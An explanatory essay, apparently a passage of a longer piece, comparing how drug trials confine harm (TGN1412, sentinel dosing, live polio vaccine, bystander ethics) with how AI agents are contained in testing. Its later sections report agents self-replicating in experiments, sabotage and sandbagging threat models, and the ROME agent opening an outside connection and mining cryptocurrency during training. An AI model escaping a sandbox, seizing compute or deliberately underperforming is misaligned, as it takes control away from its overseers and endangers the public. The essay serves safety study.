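# Why testing an AI system does not confine its harm the way a drug trial does

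## How a first-in-human trial limits who can be harmed

A first-in-human trial is the first study in which researchers give a new drug to people. Usually a few dozen healthy volunteers take part, in small groups that receive rising doses while doctors monitor them. The researchers want to find out whether people tolerate the drug and what their bodies do with it. Whether it treats a disease is mostly left to later, larger trials. First-in-human trials occasionally go badly wrong, and when they do, the harm usually falls on the handful of people who took the drug.

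Companies that build artificial intelligence (AI) also test their systems before releasing them to the public. Some of these systems can run programs and send requests over the internet, so a test could affect computers and people outside it. A drug trial confines harm by a cruder means than knowledge of the drug, and whether an AI test confines harm in the same way depends on whether it can use that means too.

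### The safeguards in order

The developer first tests the drug in animals and on cells in the laboratory. Toxicologists look for the highest dose that does not harm the animals, called the "no observed adverse effect level". How well this dose predicts safety in humans depends on how closely the animal resembles a human. The European Medicines Agency's *Guideline on strategies to identify and mitigate risks* (2017) therefore says developers have to justify their choice of species by showing whether the animal has the molecule that the drug acts on, how strongly the drug binds to it, and what happens in the cell afterwards. Even if the molecule's structure closely matches the human version, the drug may not have a similar effect.

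The developer uses these results to work out a starting dose, usually by converting the harmless animal dose into a human one and dividing it by a safety factor to leave a margin for error. That margin should be wider if the drug is a new kind, if its effects rise steeply with the dose, or if the animal model is doubtful. For healthy volunteers, the agency wants the starting dose to be below the level at which the drug should start to have its intended effect, unless the developer has a strong scientific reason for going higher.

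In sentinel dosing, one person receives the drug first, often alongside another who receives a placebo, while the rest of the group waits. The length of the wait depends on how quickly the drug acts, how long it stays in the body and how uncertain the developer is about it. The agency expects sentinel dosing for every group in the trial, including later ones at higher doses, though it allows exceptions that are scientifically justified.

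Staff raise the dose in steps, giving each new dose to a new group or to the same people after a pause. Before each increase, they review the data from the previous dose. The protocol, the trial's written plan, sets the largest permitted increase and the highest permitted exposure in advance. Staff may extend a review if they find something odd, but they must formally amend the protocol to shorten one.

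Doctors monitor participants' pulse, blood pressure, heart tracing and blood tests throughout the trial, and schedule follow-up visits in case a reaction comes late. They check the results against stopping rules. In a trial with healthy volunteers, one serious reaction in one person is enough to halt dosing, and so are two severe but non-serious reactions in the same group. The drug only has to be a possible cause of the reactions, not a proven one.

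Before any volunteer receives the drug, outsiders must also approve the trial and the volunteers must consent. In Britain, according to the Royal Statistical Society's *Report of the Working Party on Statistical Issues in First-in-Man studies* (2007), the medicines regulator has had to approve the protocol of every such trial since May 2004, and an independent ethics committee must agree. The volunteers read an information sheet on the drug and its known or suspected risks before they sign.

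### The starting dose of TGN1412

In March 2006, a drug trial in London put six men in intensive care, although all of these safeguards except sentinel dosing were nominally in place. The drug was TGN1412, an antibody from the small German company TeGenero that acts on T cells, the white blood cells that direct much of the immune response. A T cell normally needs two signals to become active, one through its own receptor for a particular foreign substance and one through a second receptor named CD28. TGN1412 could activate T cells through CD28 alone, whatever substance they were primed to recognise. In rodents it mainly increased the number of T cells that calm the immune system, and TeGenero hoped to use it to treat rheumatoid arthritis and a type of leukaemia.

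Sims, in *Calculation of the Minimum Anticipated Biological Effect Level (MABEL) and 1st dose*, explains how TeGenero chose its dose. (Sims worked at the drug company AstraZeneca and belonged to an industry taskforce on early trials.) Monkeys had tolerated 50 milligrams per kilogram of body weight. Small animals have more body surface for their weight than people do, so adjusting for surface area gives a human equivalent of 16 mg/kg. A tenfold safety factor reduces this to 1.6 mg/kg. TeGenero chose a still lower dose of 0.1 mg/kg, which was 1/160 of the human equivalent and 1/500 of the monkeys' dose.

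On paper that was a generous margin. It looks different when one asks how much of the drug's target the dose would occupy. For a man of 70 kg the dose comes to 7 mg, and in 2.5 litres of blood plasma this makes a concentration of 18.7 nanomoles per litre. (A nanomole is a count of molecules.) The antibody's dissociation constant, the concentration at which half the receptors have antibody bound to them, is 1.88 on the same scale. The occupied share is then roughly

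18.7 / (18.7 + 1.88) ≈ 0.91

and Sims arrives at 90% after allowing for the antibody that the receptors themselves take up. The expert group that the British government convened after the trial calculated 86.2% to 90.9%. A later laboratory measurement, in *Toward experimental assessment of receptor occupancy*, came out lower, at about 45% to 80%. Even the bottom of that range is a great deal for a first dose of this kind of drug. A drug that blocks a receptor may reasonably start at 90%, Sims argues, but for one that switches cells on, less than 10% would have been more fitting.

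The alternative method starts from the smallest dose expected to have any biological effect in humans, the "minimal anticipated biological effect level". Sims estimates this in two ways. In cell cultures, the mouse antibody from which TGN1412 was derived made human T cells multiply at 0.1 micrograms per millilitre. Reaching that concentration in 2.5 litres of plasma takes 0.25 mg, or about 0.003 mg/kg. The receptor calculation, set to 10% occupancy, gives about 0.001 mg/kg. If the trial had started at the lower estimate, the first dose would have been a hundredth of what the men received.

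| Step | Dose (mg/kg) |
|---|---|
| Highest harmless dose in monkeys | 50 |
| Human equivalent, by body surface | 16 |
| After a tenfold safety factor | 1.6 |
| Dose given in London | 0.1 |
| Smallest active dose, from cell cultures | about 0.003 |
| Dose occupying about 10% of receptors | about 0.001 |

These lower figures are also estimates, because nobody knew how strong the mouse antibody was compared with TGN1412, and Sims says there is no simple procedure for applying the method. Attarwala (2010), in *TGN1412*, lists the smallest-active-dose method among the reasons for the 0.1 mg/kg dose, which is hard to reconcile with this arithmetic.

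The two methods disagree so widely because the monkeys did not reliably predict how people would react. The immunologist Peter Lachmann, in a chapter for the Royal Statistical Society, could find no measurement of how strongly the antibody bound to CD28 in either monkeys or people. He doubted that correcting for a difference in binding would have closed the gap, since people seemed to be more susceptible. Laboratory work in 2010 supplied a reason. In the monkey species used for the safety tests, one class of experienced T cell lacks CD28, so the antibody could not act on those cells. Dividing the dose that was harmless in monkeys by 10, or by 160, does not help much if the monkeys could not have shown the harm.

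A low starting dose does not protect participants by itself, either. As Sims points out, the increases eventually bring the dose into the active range. The London protocol planned a fivefold first increase. At that rate, three increases from 0.001 mg/kg would reach 0.125 mg/kg, more than the dose that harmed the volunteers. Starting low may produce milder symptoms first, which staff can notice if they pause to look for them.

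### What happened to the six men

Eight healthy men took part on 13 March 2006. Six received the antibody and two received a salt solution. The infusions began at 8 a.m. and were ten minutes apart, and the last man to receive the antibody had his infusion at 9 a.m.

*Cytokine Storm in a Phase 1 Trial of the Anti-CD28 Monoclonal Antibody* (Suntharalingam, Perry and colleagues, 2006), written by the hospital doctors who later took over the men's care, describes what followed. Five of the men developed severe headaches 50 to 90 minutes after the infusion, and within 95 minutes all six had lower back pain. Fever, vomiting and diarrhoea came next, and after about four hours their blood pressure fell. The men were having a cytokine storm, a flood of the signalling proteins that immune cells use to set off inflammation. Between 12 and 16 hours after the infusion they went into intensive care, where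 their lungs and kidneys began to fail. Two needed intensive organ support, one for 8 days and the other for 16. All six survived, but one was left with patches of dead tissue on his fingers and toes, and in the weeks afterwards five had trouble concentrating and finding words.

Six men were harmed rather than one because they received their infusions only ten minutes apart. Whichever man had gone first, he would have been in pain within 95 minutes. Headache and backache might not have stopped the trial, but his blood pressure would have dropped within five hours. Waiting until the next morning to dose the others would have spared all five. Attarwala writes that the first man was already ill when the sixth received his infusion, which is just possible given the recorded times.

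Regulators found no contamination and no error in manufacture or dosing, and the staff had followed the approved protocol when giving the drug. Attarwala reports that the British regulator did find faults in the running of the trial: inadequate medical records, a physician without the right qualifications, too little assurance about the sponsor's insurance, and a failure to arrange early medical cover. The regulator attributed the reactions to an unexpected biological effect of the drug. TeGenero had foreseen that a cytokine storm was possible, and an immunologist writing on the company's letterhead had told the ethics committee that the risk was low. The regulator's medical assessor rated the balance of benefit and risk as favourable and did not query the interval between volunteers. The ethics committee asked about the £2,000 fee, which it thought high, but not about dosing eight people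 within two hours. It also asked for a simpler information sheet, and the simplified version no longer contained the words "cytokine release".

The harm stopped at six people even though the animal tests were misleading, the forecast was wrong, both sets of reviewers missed the main fault in the design, and the volunteers consented on incomplete information. The protocol called for 32 volunteers in four groups of eight, at doses of 0.1, 0.5, 2 and 5 mg/kg, with at least 14 days between groups. The 24 people in the later groups never received anything.

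### Which rules changed

From May 2006, the British regulator required a further opinion from the Commission on Human Medicines, a body of outside experts, before authorising a first trial of any antibody of this general type or any other new kind of drug aimed at the immune system. The government's expert group, led by the immunologist Gordon Duff, reported in December. According to CORDIS's *Experts call for tighter safety procedures for human drug trials*, the group's central recommendation for such trials was to give the first dose to only one person and allow enough time for a reaction before giving it to anyone else.

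The European Medicines Agency issued its first guideline on first-in-human trials in 2007. The 2017 version incorporated lessons from a disastrous French trial in early 2016, according to Pink Sheet's *EMA First-In-Human Trial Proposals Focus On Dosing, Non-Clinical Data, Study Design*. This version makes sentinel dosing the norm for every group. Developers must now also estimate both the lowest active dose and the highest harmless dose, and explain which one they used to set the starting dose.

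Two later trials were clearly more cautious, though the drugs differ too much for a strict comparison. The study in *Safety, Tolerability and Pharmacokinetics of the eNAMPT-Neutralizing ALT-100 Mab in Healthy Volunteers* had almost the same layout as the London trial, with 32 people in four groups, six on the drug and two on placebo in each, and doses starting at 0.1 mg/kg. But in every group, two sentinel volunteers went first. ALT-100 neutralises its target, so starting at 0.1 mg/kg was less worrying than it was for TGN1412. The other antibody, ERY974, does activate T cells. *Determination of starting dose of the T cell-redirecting bispecific antibody ERY974* reports calculated starting doses of 4.9 nanograms per kilogram based on the smallest active dose and 3.2 based on animal tests. The developers chose 3, which is about 33,000 times less by weight than the London dose. TGN1412 was later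 tested again under a new name and owner, and it caused no adverse effects in a new first-stage trial in 2013, according to BioCentury's *TGN1412* (2015).

### Why the trial can do without an accurate forecast

If staff stop dosing at the first serious reaction, the number of people harmed cannot exceed the number who have taken the drug by then. That number is one if a sentinel volunteer is dosed first, and six if a group of six is dosed together. This limit holds however dangerous the drug is and however badly its developer has misjudged it, because it depends only on how many people have taken the drug. The Royal Statistical Society makes the same point about a model application with three volunteers per group, where at most three people are at risk at each step.

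The ceiling holds only if staff control the supply, so that no one gets the drug unless staff administer it. The harm must also stay in the body of the person who took the drug. A live virus given in a trial, for instance, may spread to people outside the study. And the ceiling stays low only if harm appears before many others have had the drug.

That last condition failed with fialuridine, a drug against hepatitis B whose trials Attarwala also reviews. Animals had tolerated doses a hundred times higher than the human one. A pilot study treated 43 patients for two or four weeks and found no sign of liver damage. In the 13th week of the next trial, one patient's liver began to fail, and the researchers stopped the drug for everyone. Seven more patients fell severely ill after that. Five died, and two survived only with liver transplants. Stopping the drug came too late for these patients,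 who had been taking it for weeks, but it protected everyone who had not yet started.

A trial that passes quietly, on the other hand, proves surprisingly little. Suppose a drug seriously harms a share *p* of the people who take it. The chance that *n* volunteers all escape is (1 − *p*) multiplied by itself *n* times. To find the highest rate still reasonably compatible with no harm at all, statisticians set this chance at 5% and solve for *p*:

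*p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*)

If none of six volunteers is injured, the upper 95% confidence limit on the drug's injury rate is 39%. A drug with that rate would leave all six unharmed about one time in twenty. *Statistical design considerations for pilot studies transitioning therapies* recommends this kind of calculation for small safety studies in which nothing has gone wrong. A better-known shortcut, 3 divided by *n*, would give 50% for six people, but it is meant for samples above 30, as *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* notes.

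Larger trials narrow the range of possible harm rates slowly. Among British first-in-human studies with healthy volunteers and a placebo or other control group, the Royal Statistical Society found a median of 36 people on the drug. If all 36 received the same dose and none were harmed, the true rate of harm could still be as high as 8%. They are actually spread over several doses, so the upper bound for any one dose is higher. The 43 patients in the fialuridine pilot give an upper bound of just under 7%, and only for harm that appears within a month.

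A bad result in a small group is much stronger evidence than a good one. All six men given the antibody TGN1412 reacted and neither of the two given placebo did, which is only a modest result in a standard significance test (a probability of 0.036 if the drug had made no difference). Yet no one doubted that TGN1412 was the cause, since the salt water in the placebo does not cause organ failure and all six men fell ill on the same timetable. A small group is good for detecting common, fast and severe harm but is a poor basis for calling a drug safe, so after six good results the next step is another small group with another sentinel.

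### The basic terms for AI

An AI model is a computer program whose behaviour comes mostly from a very large set of numbers. In training, a computer adjusts these numbers repeatedly to improve the model's outputs. The final numbers, called the model weights, are saved in a file. Anyone with a copy of the file and suitable computers can run the model, and the copy works exactly as the original does.

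An AI agent is a model that takes actions through tools, whereas many models only answer questions. The agent writes a command, such as one to run code or fetch a web page. Ordinary software carries out the command and returns the result, and the agent then writes the next command. This can go on for hundreds of steps without a person looking at any of them. What an agent can affect depends on the tools, passwords and network connections it can use.

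Developers usually test agents in a sandbox, a computing environment meant to keep what runs inside it from affecting anything outside. It may be a simulated computer with no internet connection, or with access to only a few approved sites. Each test is a task, such as repairing a faulty program or finding a security hole. One attempt by a model at one task is an evaluation run, and a developer may start thousands of runs, many at the same time.

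Release means making a model available to people outside the company. Some companies publish the weights, while others keep them and let customers send requests to the company's own computers. A developer's staff and automated systems may use the model inside the company to write code or help with research well before it is released, and sometimes when it is never released. This is called internal use or internal deployment.

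Exposure is any period in which a substance or system can act on something it could harm. In a drug trial, exposure begins for each volunteer when the infusion starts, and a staff member decides when that is. With an AI agent, exposure can begin during training, an evaluation run or internal use, as soon as the agent has a working route to something it could harm.

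## When a tested substance gets beyond the volunteer

Stopping a drug trial confines the harm to people who took the drug only if the drug stays in their bodies. This is nearly true of ordinary drugs, because the body breaks down most of a tablet or an antibody, and any traces that reach the sewer do not multiply. Small exceptions include radioactive iodine, which can expose a patient's household to radiation, and drugs that pass into breast milk. Products that contain live viruses or animal tissue are a larger exception, because they can cause infections that keep spreading to other people after dosing stops.

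### Live vaccines

Oral polio vaccine contains live, weakened poliovirus. The virus multiplies in the gut, and the vaccinated child excretes it. Where sanitation is poor, other people swallow it, which can help protect them too, as the Global Polio Eradication Initiative's *Variant Poliovirus (cVDPV)* explains. But where few people are immune, the virus keeps passing from person to person and, in rare cases, mutates back into a form that paralyses.

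These vaccine-derived strains now paralyse more people than wild polio does. WHO's *Polio Global update* (2026) lists 246 vaccine-derived cases and 52 wild cases in 2025, and 112 vaccine-derived and 18 wild cases in 2026 up to 11 August. Health workers have given more than 10 billion doses since 2000, according to Gavi, the vaccine alliance, so the risk per dose is tiny. The same vaccine also brought wild polio close to eradication. But people paralysed in these outbreaks may never have received a dose, and may live far from anyone who did.

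Candido, Dellicour and colleagues (2025), in *Historical and current spatiotemporal patterns of wild and vaccine-derived poliovirus spread*, measured how far type 2 vaccine-derived polio spread in 75 outbreaks, which paralysed 3,120 people in 39 countries between May 2016 and September 2023. Most outbreaks were small, with a median of five cases, but the largest had reached 578 and was continuing. The median outbreak spread 231 km from its first case, and one spread 4,442 km. A strain from Nigeria reached 21 other African countries, and in late 2024 laboratories found related strains in the wastewater of 16 European cities. Huseynov, Saxentoff and colleagues (2025), in *Notes from the Field*, report no human infections linked to those findings.

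In 2016 health authorities around the world stopped using the type 2 vaccine in routine immunisation, but outbreaks already under way continued. Health workers fought them with emergency campaigns of the same live vaccine, and these campaigns started new outbreaks.

Researchers therefore took unusual care when they first tested two new, more stable versions in people, in Antwerp in 2017. Van Damme, De Coster and colleagues (2019), in *The safety and immunogenicity of two novel live attenuated monovalent (serotype 2)*, describe a purpose-built unit, nicknamed Poliopolis, where two groups of 15 volunteers stayed in turn. Staff dosed the first three volunteers one at a time, 48 hours apart, to protect the others. To protect people outside the unit, the researchers kept each group inside for 28 days and captured and decontaminated anything that might contain the virus. They also turned away people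 who handled food for a living or had close contact with anyone unvaccinated.

Twenty-eight of the 30 volunteers shed the vaccine virus in their stools. About a quarter of those who received one of the candidate vaccines were still shedding it after 36 days, when the confinement was already over. They were free to go home, but the researchers asked them to stay in Belgium and use chemical toilets until the shedding stopped, so containment in those last weeks depended on their cooperation.

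The shed virus showed little sign of regaining its ability to paralyse. Health workers have used the new type of vaccine widely since March 2021, and it has started fewer outbreaks than the old one. But by September 2023, Candido and colleagues could link six outbreaks to it. Such outbreaks need a long chain of infections among people with little immunity, so a trial in thirty healthy, previously vaccinated adults could hardly have revealed them.

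### Gene therapies and animal organs

Many gene therapies use a virus to carry a gene into the patient's cells. Some of that virus may leave the body in faeces, urine or saliva, or through sores. The US Food and Drug Administration calls this shedding, and its *Design and Analysis of Shedding Studies for Virus or Bacteria-Based Gene Therapy* (2015) recommends how developers should measure it.

Monitoring depends mainly on whether the virus can still multiply. Most viruses used as carriers cannot, because developers have disabled them, and the agency accepts shedding data starting from the second phase of trials. If the virus can multiply, as some viruses designed to destroy tumours do, the agency wants the data from the first trial onwards. Staff might take samples on days 1, 3, 7 and 10 and then weekly, usually until three in a row show nothing detectable. A test for viral genes can pick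 up harmless fragments, so staff should follow a positive result with a test of whether the material infects cells. Some viruses, such as herpes, lie dormant and reappear unpredictably, and patients with weak immune systems may shed virus for much longer.

The FDA does not usually require developers to monitor the patient's contacts, because it considers transmission extremely unlikely. Developers instead infer the contacts' safety from the patient's samples. The inference is reasonable for a virus that cannot multiply, but for one that can, its reliability depends on how well the laboratory test reflects infection in real life. If the data suggest that transmission is possible, the FDA asks developers to consult it about monitoring contacts.

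Animal organs bring a less predictable risk, since the donor may carry an infection that nobody has looked for. Pigs, the usual donors, also have retroviruses in their DNA, some of which can infect human cells in the laboratory. In 2022 surgeons in Maryland transplanted a pig's heart into David Bennett, and doctors later found a pig virus that screening had missed. He died after two months. It is unclear whether the virus contributed, and there was no sign that it had spread to anyone else. American public health guidelines from 2001 call for recipients to be monitored for life and to tell their close contacts about the risk of infection. Lifelong monitoring is hard to reconcile with a volunteer's usual right to leave a study at any time.

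### What researchers owe to bystanders

A bystander is someone a study can harm even though they take no part in it. American research rules barely mention bystanders other than fetuses and breastfed infants. The University of Washington's *Clinical trials’ ethical liability* reports the legal scholar Seema Shah's complaint that ethics committees have a duty only to research subjects and that "no one is on the hook" for anyone else.

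Shah served on an expert panel that advised the US National Institutes of Health on deliberately infecting volunteers with Zika virus, and that experience led to *Bystander risk, social value, and ethics of human research* (Shah, Kimmelman and colleagues, 2018). Zika can spread through sex and damage a fetus. The panel thought the risk to consenting volunteers was acceptable, but it wanted the risk to others to be "near zero". Nobody knew how long a volunteer would remain infectious, so the study could not meet that standard, and the panel advised against going ahead. It also doubted that the study would be valuable enough, because vaccine developers did not plan to wait for the results.

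Several of the people in this debate met at a workshop held by the US Office for Human Research Protections (OHRP), summarised in OHRP's *Review of Third-Party Research Risk* (2021). They broadly agreed that bystanders deserve protection but disagreed about who should provide it. The ethicist Jonathan Kimmelman wanted ethics committees to do it, because no other established body reviews research in this way. The committees would ask whether a study endangers bystanders and whether someone is already managing the risk. If no one is, they would require a better plan. The philosopher Daniel Hausman thought that bystanders have at least as strong a claim to protection as volunteers, because they are not informed about the study and have no say in it. But he expected overloaded committees to do the job badly. He offered no alternative, so Kimmelman's proposal is the more practical one.

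David Resnik, a bioethicist, wanted to limit the duty to identifiable people, since anything wider starts to resemble general policymaking. Shah objected that it is often impossible to name in advance the people a volunteer might harm. Jonathan Herington, a philosopher, went further and doubted that rules designed for individual volunteers could extend to a whole population. Some people will object to any study, and if the risk falls on everybody, they cannot opt out unless the study stops. He preferred to ask whether the risks and benefits are fairly distributed, and who has the authority to decide.

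Consent raises the same difficulty. In some HIV studies, volunteers stop their medication so that researchers can see whether a new treatment controls the virus. The researchers can warn a volunteer's regular partner and offer that partner preventive drugs, but they may never learn about casual partners. A researcher at the workshop knew of two volunteers who had infected their regular partners even after the partners had received counselling. If researchers ask a partner for consent, they also have to decide whether a refusal should keep the volunteer out of the study.

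When nobody can ask people for their consent, the remaining protection is to limit the risk to them. Holly Fernandez Lynch, a bioethicist and lawyer who had also served on the Zika panel, argued that "near zero" is stricter than the rule for research subjects who have not consented, who may face "minimal" risk, or about as much as daily life involves. She also considered the looser standard of negligence law, under which people may impose reasonable risks on others without asking. Shah wanted particular caution with unfamiliar dangers, because people cannot guard against what they have no reason to expect. Applying any of these limits requires an estimate of the risk to outsiders, which the Zika panel did not have.

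### Laboratories that handle dangerous pathogens

A pathogen can endanger bystanders before anyone has made a product from it. In August 1978 Janet Parker, a medical photographer at the University of Birmingham, fell ill with smallpox, which by then had disappeared from the wild. She did not work with the virus, but her darkroom was one floor above a laboratory that did. She died in September. Her mother caught the disease and survived, and health officials traced and vaccinated hundreds of contacts. A government inquiry blamed the laboratory and suspected that the virus had travelled through an air duct, but the route is still disputed. Only two laboratories in the world now have permission to keep the virus, after the others destroyed or gave up their stocks.

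METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, thinks AI development resembles pathogen research more than ordinary product testing. Its *AI models can be dangerous before public deployment* (January 2025) argues that testing before release suits products that mainly endanger the consumer, such as cars, toys and medical devices. A powerful model could endanger the public before release, for instance if thieves stole it. Society expects pathogen researchers to have strong security long before they have a product, and METR wants the same from AI developers. The strength of this argument by analogy depends on what makes pathogens hard to confine.

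### What makes exposure possible to confine

Suppose that staff give a product to *n* people and that each affected person passes it on to *R* others on average. The expected number of people affected is then

*n* × (1 + *R* + *R*² + *R*³ + …)

For an ordinary drug, *R* is zero and the total is *n*. If six people receive a product with an *R* of 0.5, the total comes to 12. If *R* is 2, the total passes 12,000 after ten rounds of transmission and keeps growing until the virus runs short of susceptible people or someone intervenes. Stopping the trial keeps *n* from rising but does not change *R*. The isolation unit in Antwerp was an attempt to hold *R* at zero through physical separation.

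For *R* to rise above zero, a product must reach other people without anyone giving it to them. To keep spreading, it must also copy itself. A live virus does both. Radioactive iodine and disabled gene-therapy viruses can get out of the patient, but they cannot copy themselves, so the amount that staff administered limits how much harm they can do. Genetically modified human cells may multiply inside a patient, but they do not infect anyone else, so the FDA leaves them out of its shedding guidance.

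Confinement is also easier if the thing inside does not adapt to barriers. A wall or filter that worked yesterday will then probably work tomorrow, and people can learn how reliable it is by testing it. Pathogens are an intermediate case. They mutate, and over many infections some come to evade immunity or drugs, but a virus does not identify a barrier and search for a way around it.

### How an AI agent compares

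A capable AI agent could lack all three of these protections. It can copy itself only if it can read the file that holds its weights and has somewhere to send a copy. An agent may run tools in a sandbox while its weights are stored on a separate server that it cannot access. An agent also needs access to reach a distant computer, but once it has that access, it can act there without moving its weights.

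Adaptation depends less on what the developer has connected. An agent can read an error message and try something else, many times within one evaluation run. The next volunteer in a drug trial receives the same drug, but the next agent in a sandbox may be more capable and may find a flaw that the sandbox's builders did not know about. A thousand uneventful runs with one model are therefore rather weak evidence that the same sandbox will contain a better one.

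In other ways software is easier to contain than a virus. Almost anyone without immunity can host polio, but a large AI model needs powerful and expensive computers, usually with specialised chips. This limits where a stolen or escaped copy could run, although smaller models need less. A copy that is not running does nothing by itself, and whoever controls the computer can switch off a running copy, which no one can do to an infection.

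Switching off an agent does not undo what it has already done to other systems or delete the model's weights. As METR points out, a developer can end the risks of using a model internally by no longer using it, but the model still exists and someone could steal it. If a copy is running on someone else's computer, the developer has to find it and then persuade the owner to turn it off.

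## What an AI agent can reach, and whether isolation can be guaranteed

To judge whether an AI agent is safely contained, an assessor needs a list of everything it can affect. A tablet affects only the person who swallows it, but what an agent can affect depends on how engineers have set up that system. A list for the released product may be wrong for the version that staff use inside the company, because internal systems can have different safeguards and permissions (Stix, Pistillo and colleagues, 2025, *AI Behind Closed Doors*).

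### The inventory for one coding agent

Suppose a company asks an agent to speed up the program that prepares its training data. The agent runs commands in a sandbox, downloads software packages from the internet and hands the finished code to an engineer. An assessor might find these routes out of the sandbox:

| Route | What this agent has | What it could affect |
|---|---|---|
| Network | A connection for downloading packages | Any computer the same connection reaches |
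| Credentials | A password for the company's code store | Every project the password opens |
| Shared services | A queue for test jobs, which other teams also use | Other teams' work and computing power |
| Other agents | A second agent that reviews its code | Whatever the second agent may do |
| Staff | An engineer who reads its summary | Whatever the engineer approves or runs |
| Code | The finished program | Every machine that runs it |
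| Training data | The text the program prepares, and records of the agent's own work | Later models |

Most of these routes give more access than they appear to. A password for one project often opens others, and a queue that accepts test jobs may accept any other job too. Engineers can narrow such routes by issuing a password that opens only one project, or by keeping copies of approved packages inside the sandbox and removing the internet connection.

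The finished code is harder to deal with, because it is what the company wants from the agent. It runs later, on other machines and with permissions that the agent may never have had. Training data can reach further still. *Let It Flow* (2025) describes ROME, a coding agent built by researchers affiliated with the Chinese company Alibaba. ROME's training data included about 300 billion tokens (fragments of words) of recorded work by stronger models, among them Anthropic's Claude. Any fault in those records that the researchers' filters missed could pass into ROME, a different company's agent.

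### Copying itself out

In self-exfiltration, a model copies its own weights to a place its developer does not control. After the model reads the weights file and sends it out, the copy still needs a computer powerful enough to run it, and it has to keep its access to that computer by paying for it or avoiding detection.

The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) tests each of the skills a model would need to replicate itself separately. According to its *Frontier AI Trends Report*, the five best models in the third quarter of 2025 did well at the early steps, such as obtaining computing power and money, but worse at installing themselves on new computers and keeping access. Transformer's *AI is making dangerous lab work accessible to novices, UK’s AISI finds* reports that success on AISI's self-replication tests rose from under 5% to over 60% in two years. The institute still thought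 models were "currently unlikely to succeed in real-world conditions".

In *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate*, Air, Volkov and colleagues (2026) at Palisade Research combined the steps. They told each agent to break into a second computer, copy a model onto it and start the copy. They counted an attempt as a success if the copy answered requests.

| Model | Attempts, without refusals | Ended in a working copy |
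|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4 (May 2025) | 36 | 6% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 (November 2025) | 37 | 16% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026) | 36 | 81% |
| GPT-5 (August 2025) | 47 | 0% |
| GPT-5.1 (November 2025) | 85 | 0% |
| GPT-5.4 (March 2026) | 36 | 33% |
| Qwen3.5-122B-A10B | 47 | 19% |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 48 | 33% |

Anthropic's models went from 6% to 81% in nine months. The two Qwen models matter because Alibaba publishes their weights, so nobody has to steal them, and because the smaller model needed only one specialised processor.

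These rates are high partly because each target had one simple weakness and no further defences. The Claude and GPT models also copied Qwen's weights rather than their own, which stay on Anthropic's and OpenAI's servers. The experiment therefore did not test whether these models could get hold of their own weights, which is presumably the step those companies guard best.

The zeros in the table are also uncertain. By the calculation used for drug volunteers, no success in 85 attempts is compatible with a true success rate of up to 3.5%, and at that rate a thousand runs would produce about 35 working copies. GPT-5.4 refused in 46 of its 82 runs, and the table leaves those out because a refusal does not show that the model is unable to do the task. A developer relying on refusals would want to know how much they depend on the wording of the request.

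The experiment measured the models' ability to replicate, not their inclination, because the prompt told them what to do. AISI had no evidence of models trying to replicate spontaneously. Air and colleagues cite two earlier experiments in which models did try. In one, more than half of the models tried under operational pressure. In the other, some tried to copy their weights to an outside server after learning that they would be replaced. The experimenters created the pressure in both cases, so the results are compatible with AISI's.

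### Sabotage

An agent can commit sabotage without escaping confinement if it has permission to change work that people rely on and reviewers miss the change. Clymer, Duan and colleagues (2025), in *Bare Minimum Mitigations for Autonomous AI Development*, describe how this could happen once agents do much of a company's research. An agent could plant harmful material in training data, falsify a safety experiment or insert faults into code. An agent assigned to check other models could fail to report what they do wrong. Acharya and Delaney, in *Managing Risks from Internal AI Systems*, call it "successor sabotage" when a model corrupts the development of later ones.

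The agent in the inventory is well placed for this because it works on the program that prepares training data. Cutting its internet connection would make no difference. The engineer's review protects the company, and automated tests are a weak substitute for it. When ROME's developers examined the example solutions they had collected for training, they found that a "non-negligible" share passed the tests but contained logical errors. Nobody suspects sabotage there, but if accidental errors get past the tests, an agent trying to hide one would probably succeed at least as often.

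There is less direct evidence that models can secretly spoil a research project than that they can self-replicate. AISI tested a related skill, sandbagging, in which a model deliberately does badly on a test to seem less capable than it is. Some models can do this in controlled settings when told to, according to techUK's *UK AI Security Institute releases inaugural Frontier AI Trends Report*. A low score is therefore not necessarily proof that a model is too weak to escape. Secretly spoiling research would be much harder than sandbagging on instruction, because the model would have to keep up the deception through many rounds of other people's checks.

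### Taking computing power

An agent can also acquire resources that nobody gave it for its task, such as computing power or money. To do this, it needs something valuable within reach and a way to use it. An agent in training often already has something valuable within reach, because it runs on expensive hardware.

The best-known case is an agent called ROME. While researchers were training it, Alibaba Cloud's firewall reported a burst of security violations from the training servers. Some of the traffic was probing the internal network, and some looked like cryptocurrency mining, which uses heavy computation to earn digital coins. The researchers first suspected a wrongly configured server or an outside attacker. But the violations recurred at irregular intervals over several runs, so the team compared the times of the alerts with the training records. The suspicious traffic coincided with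 episodes in which the agent was running code, and the logs recorded the agent issuing the commands.

In the most serious instance, the agent opened an outgoing connection to an outside computer that could allow remote access from there. It also diverted processors from training to mining cryptocurrency. Neither action was requested in the task prompts or required for the tasks. ROME is not an especially large model. The Block's *Alibaba-linked AI agent hijacked GPUs for unauthorized crypto mining, researchers say* (2026) gives its size as 30 billion parameters, the numbers that make up the weights, with about 3 billion in use at a time.

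The firewall's alerts match the training logs, which is fairly good evidence that the agent's commands caused the traffic. It is much less clear why the agent issued them. The researchers call the behaviour an "instrumental" side effect of reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding it for completing tasks, but they do not explain how mining could have raised the agent's score. Their short account also omits extracts from the logs, the number of episodes and who would have received the coins.

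Readers on the forum LessWrong, in *The first confirmed instance of an LLM going rogue*, discussed other explanations: an outside attacker had planted instructions for the agent, an employee was using it to mine cryptocurrency, or the researchers had made the story up. One commenter found it hard to believe that a competent team reading the logs would miss an employee's code or a planted instruction. That is reasonable, but only the team has seen the logs, so readers have to trust its account of them. It seems possible that someone planted an instruction in one of the more than 20,000 public code projects that the training tasks drew on.

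The dispute has limited bearing on containment, because under every explanation except invention, code on the training servers could reach the internal network and an outside computer. The researchers had assumed that the sandbox prevented this, and learned otherwise from the cloud provider's firewall. The headline of Axios' *This AI agent freed itself and started secretly mining crypto* (2026) overstates the incident, since the researchers do not report that ROME's weights left the servers. Axios adds that the researchers tightened the restrictions on the model. They also trained it on tasks that tempted it to break rules, such as a coding job made easier by altering protected system files, together with examples of safe behaviour. Such training may make the agent less likely to use an open network route, but developers still have to close the route.

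A model could escape control while still inside the company by commandeering the company's servers and starting more copies of itself on them. This would be a rogue deployment, meaning a set of agents running autonomously without human knowledge or permission. Clymer and colleagues therefore want developers to have tools that detect large, unintended uses of computing power by their own agents.

### How permitted outputs carry information out

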